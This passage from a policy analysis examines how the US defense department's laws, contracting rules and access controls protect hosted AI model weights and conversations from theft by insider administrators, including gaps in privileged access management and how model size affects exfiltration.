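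Section 1512 should have produced a firmer measure. Congress gave the department until 16 June 2026, 180 days from 18 December 2025, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy has to address data leakage, tampering and "model extraction", among other threats, and set standards for auditing and monitoring. Model extraction usually means imitating a model by sending it many questions, which an ordinary user can do. Congress did not mention insiders or administrators in this section.

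The department does not appear to have published the policy. After mid-July 2026, the DoW CIO's public library listed the AI guide but no separate AI security policy. The policy may still exist, since the same page has memos that only people with a department smart card can open. Congress also wanted a report on AI security, including gaps in existing measures, by 31 August. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published that month, treated the report as still to come, and no public version appears to have followed.

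Section 1513 is the most relevant law for administrators of hosted AI. It lists model weights, source code and training data among the things the department must protect. The security framework it requires must address theft and insider threats, and its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must then amend its contracting rules, or take similar action, to make companies comply.

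The insider-threat clause refers to risks posed "to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense" and doesn't mention a cloud company's engineers. The department could still cover them, because the framework must address all relevant aspects of security and theft in general. Congress also told the department to weigh each requirement's benefits against how much it would slow AI down, which gives companies an argument against strict limits on their staff.

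Congress set a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a status update on the framework, but none for the framework itself. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the contract requirements follow once the department has developed the framework. As of early December 2026, no framework appears to be public.

Congress wanted the AI framework to extend existing schemes where feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the CMMC's second phase, which was due to begin on 10 November. It revised its contracting rules in July to reflect the suspension (Department of War, 2026). In September, officials were still going through companies' suggestions for reforming the programme (Harper, 2026). The department could build the AI framework on other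 standards, but the suspension probably won't speed up the framework.

Members of Congress have proposed measures aimed more directly at insiders. A June 2026 bill, S. 4656, would count the theft or unauthorized copying of model weights as an incident. An amendment submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) the same month would have the department issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats and espionage.

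*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a broader proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. It would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the department who has access to their model weights, certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it.

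Such a list would be useful, because the department can hardly judge whether a supplier's administrators have too much access without knowing who they are. But the bill is mainly about reporting, so a company could disclose that 400 employees can open the weights without having to reduce the number. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### Do model weights have an owner?

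After the leak, Sherman told the owners of classified repositories to limit access to each one to people who needed it for their duties. No public rule clearly limits access to model weights in the same way.

Need to know applies to classified information, and a commercial model's weights probably aren't classified when they arrive. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The weights normally belong to the developer, which may be running the same model for the public. Staff would generally have to handle a copy on a secret network under that network's rules, but that doesn't settle who decides which administrators may copy it.

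If the department has trained a model further on secret reports, the need-to-know rule ought to apply to its weights as it does to the reports. Whoever controls the reports ought to have a say in who can use the model.

The Department of Defense's guide makes project, data and system owners responsible for access policies and permissions, but it describes this job in terms of the data used to train and test a model. Cybersecurity teams assess how securely models are stored. The word "weights" appears only in the advice on disposal, where staff have to account for them when they shut a system down. The department also recommends keeping models in a secure catalogue where other teams can find and reuse them. This helps avoid paying for the same model twice, but like a searchable archive of intelligence, it is in tension with the need-to-know principle.

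The Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, argues that the traditional rules for classified material, which officials wrote for documents and databases, don't deal properly with model weights. Companies have an interest in clearer and perhaps lighter rules, but the department's own guide seems to support the group's argument.

Legal ownership of fine-tuned weights is also an open question in defense contracts, according to the National Law Review, which notes that the standard clauses on data rights were not designed for AI. If a contractor fine-tunes a model on Army maintenance records, the contractor may consider the new weights its product while the Army office considers them government data. Each could then assume that the other is reviewing which administrators can open them.

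The department's existing rules on critical program information could make someone clearly responsible for protecting some model weights. The rules are meant for technology whose loss would erode the military's technical advantage. The guide suggests an intelligence assessment of whether an AI system provides such an advantage. If it does, the rules should apply. The department has not said publicly whether it has applied them to any model's weights.

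Even if a model's weights had an owner, the need-to-know rule would fit them poorly, because an engineer learns almost nothing from looking at a trillion numbers and the harm comes from copying them. A more useful rule would separate permission to run a model from permission to copy it, and specify who approves copies.

### What a PAM tool can limit

The Air Force investigators found that a technician can maintain a classified network without access to the intelligence on it. Maintaining a hosted AI model without access to its weights is harder, because the model-serving software has to read the weights before it can answer questions.

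That software runs under a service account, an account that belongs to a program. It has standing permission to open the weights and, if they are encrypted, to use the key. An administrator who controls the service account, or the host it runs on, may therefore be able to copy the weights even if her own account has no permission to open them.

Privileged access management (PAM) helps with some maintenance jobs much more than others:

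| Job | What the PAM tool can limit | What it only records |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a stuck model | She can restart the program but not open stored files | That she restarted it |
| Updating the serving software | Who installs the update, on which server and when | Which update she installed; someone else has to check what it does |
| Repairing the host's operating system | Who gets full control of the host, and for how long | What she does with that control |

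Restarting is probably the most common of these jobs, so narrow rights could cover much of the routine work. But once the tool has given an administrator full control of a host, it can't reliably distinguish a repair from a theft. It can record her session and end it after two hours. The recording may deter her and would help investigators afterwards, but it won't stop a theft unless somebody is watching at the time.

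A component cannot usefully make the service account's rights temporary, because the model has to answer questions all day. The component can have the PAM tool hold the account's password and change it regularly, so that no person knows it. It can also limit the account to the files it needs, as the Zero Trust activity on denying access by default already requires.

Splitting the work between administrators would offer more protection. If one runs the host and another controls the encryption keys, neither can easily change the system to release the weights, although the host administrator might still reach whatever the server has already decrypted. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that access. A component could also require two people to approve any change. The department's guide lists this "dual authorization" as a priority for AI systems in development but not for those in use,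 whose weights may be just as valuable.

### Why size matters

The 2023 orders on printing and phones responded to a leak of documents. They do very little to protect a model's weights, because a large model is far too big to print or photograph. The table compares some typical sizes, assuming 2,500 characters to a page and two characters for each byte of weights.

| Material | Approximate size | Pages if printed |
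|---|---|---|
| A 35-page report | 90 kilobytes | 35 |
| 10,000 two-page conversations | 50 megabytes | 20,000 |
| A model with 8 billion parameters, at one byte each | 8 gigabytes | 6.4 million |
| A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 800 million |

Photographing the largest model nonstop at one page per second would take about 25 years. The old measures still make sense for conversations, because a prompt that contains an extract from a secret report may fit on one page. An administrator could photograph that page or copy it by hand, as Laatsch did with classified material.

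Controls on removable drives and outbound transfers matter much more for weights. The guide's list for deployed systems includes restrictions on storage media and the ports that accept them, as well as network boundaries that block traffic unless someone has allowed it. Its list for systems in development includes the network boundaries but none of the storage media controls, even though finished weights exist there too. The department's general security rules may fill that gap.

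Transfers out of a network are also easier to judge than transfers inside it. An administrator may have good reasons to move a terabyte between two servers, such as making a backup or starting a second copy of the model, but there are few good reasons to send a terabyte out of SIPRNet. An alert at the boundary should therefore produce fewer false alarms than one on the server.

Small models get less protection from their size. An eight-gigabyte model fits on an ordinary thumb drive, and transferring it would not stand out much in a busy network's records. A small model can still be sensitive if the department has trained it on classified material.

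Random exit inspections, like the Air Force's quarterly ones, could in principle find a drive, but one the size of a matchbox is easier to miss than a folder of papers. Inspections at an Air Force vault also don't cover a cloud company's data centre.

### Are the existing protections enough?

The administrators of hosted AI arguably need no special rules. On a classified system they all have clearances, user activity monitoring should record much of what they do, and the networks are cut off from the internet. Even if a commercial model's weights did not count as national defense information under the Espionage Act, prosecutors could charge an administrator who stole them for a foreign government with trade secret theft, which carries up to 15 years in prison.

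Nobody appears to have publicly reported an administrator taking a model's weights from a Defense Department server. Teixeira and Laatsch both took intelligence.

A thief may also find it easier to steal the same weights from the developer's own systems, where engineers work with them every day and the model serves customers over the internet. If those systems are less secure than a secret cloud, further limits on the cloud's administrators would do little to keep the model out of foreign hands. This is probably the best of the arguments, but it doesn't apply to models the department has trained on its own classified data or to users' conversations, because the developer's public systems hold neither.

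The lack of known thefts is weaker evidence. The department announced its agreements with eight companies for classified networks only in May 2026, and it might well keep a theft secret. Weights have also leaked outside the military. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of the company's models. He did not say whether the employee was an administrator, but every organization that holds a copy of a model's weights adds people who could leak them.

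The existing protections also differ in strength. Neither Teixeira's clearance nor the network's isolation stopped him, but he was carrying paper, and isolation should work much better against someone who has to move a terabyte. UAM depends on whether someone has written triggers for model weights and whether the supplier's contract requires monitoring.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to GenAI.mil, because the requirements for clearances and user activity monitoring (UAM) don't cover unclassified services. The remaining safeguards are background checks, the provider's own controls and the threat of prosecution.
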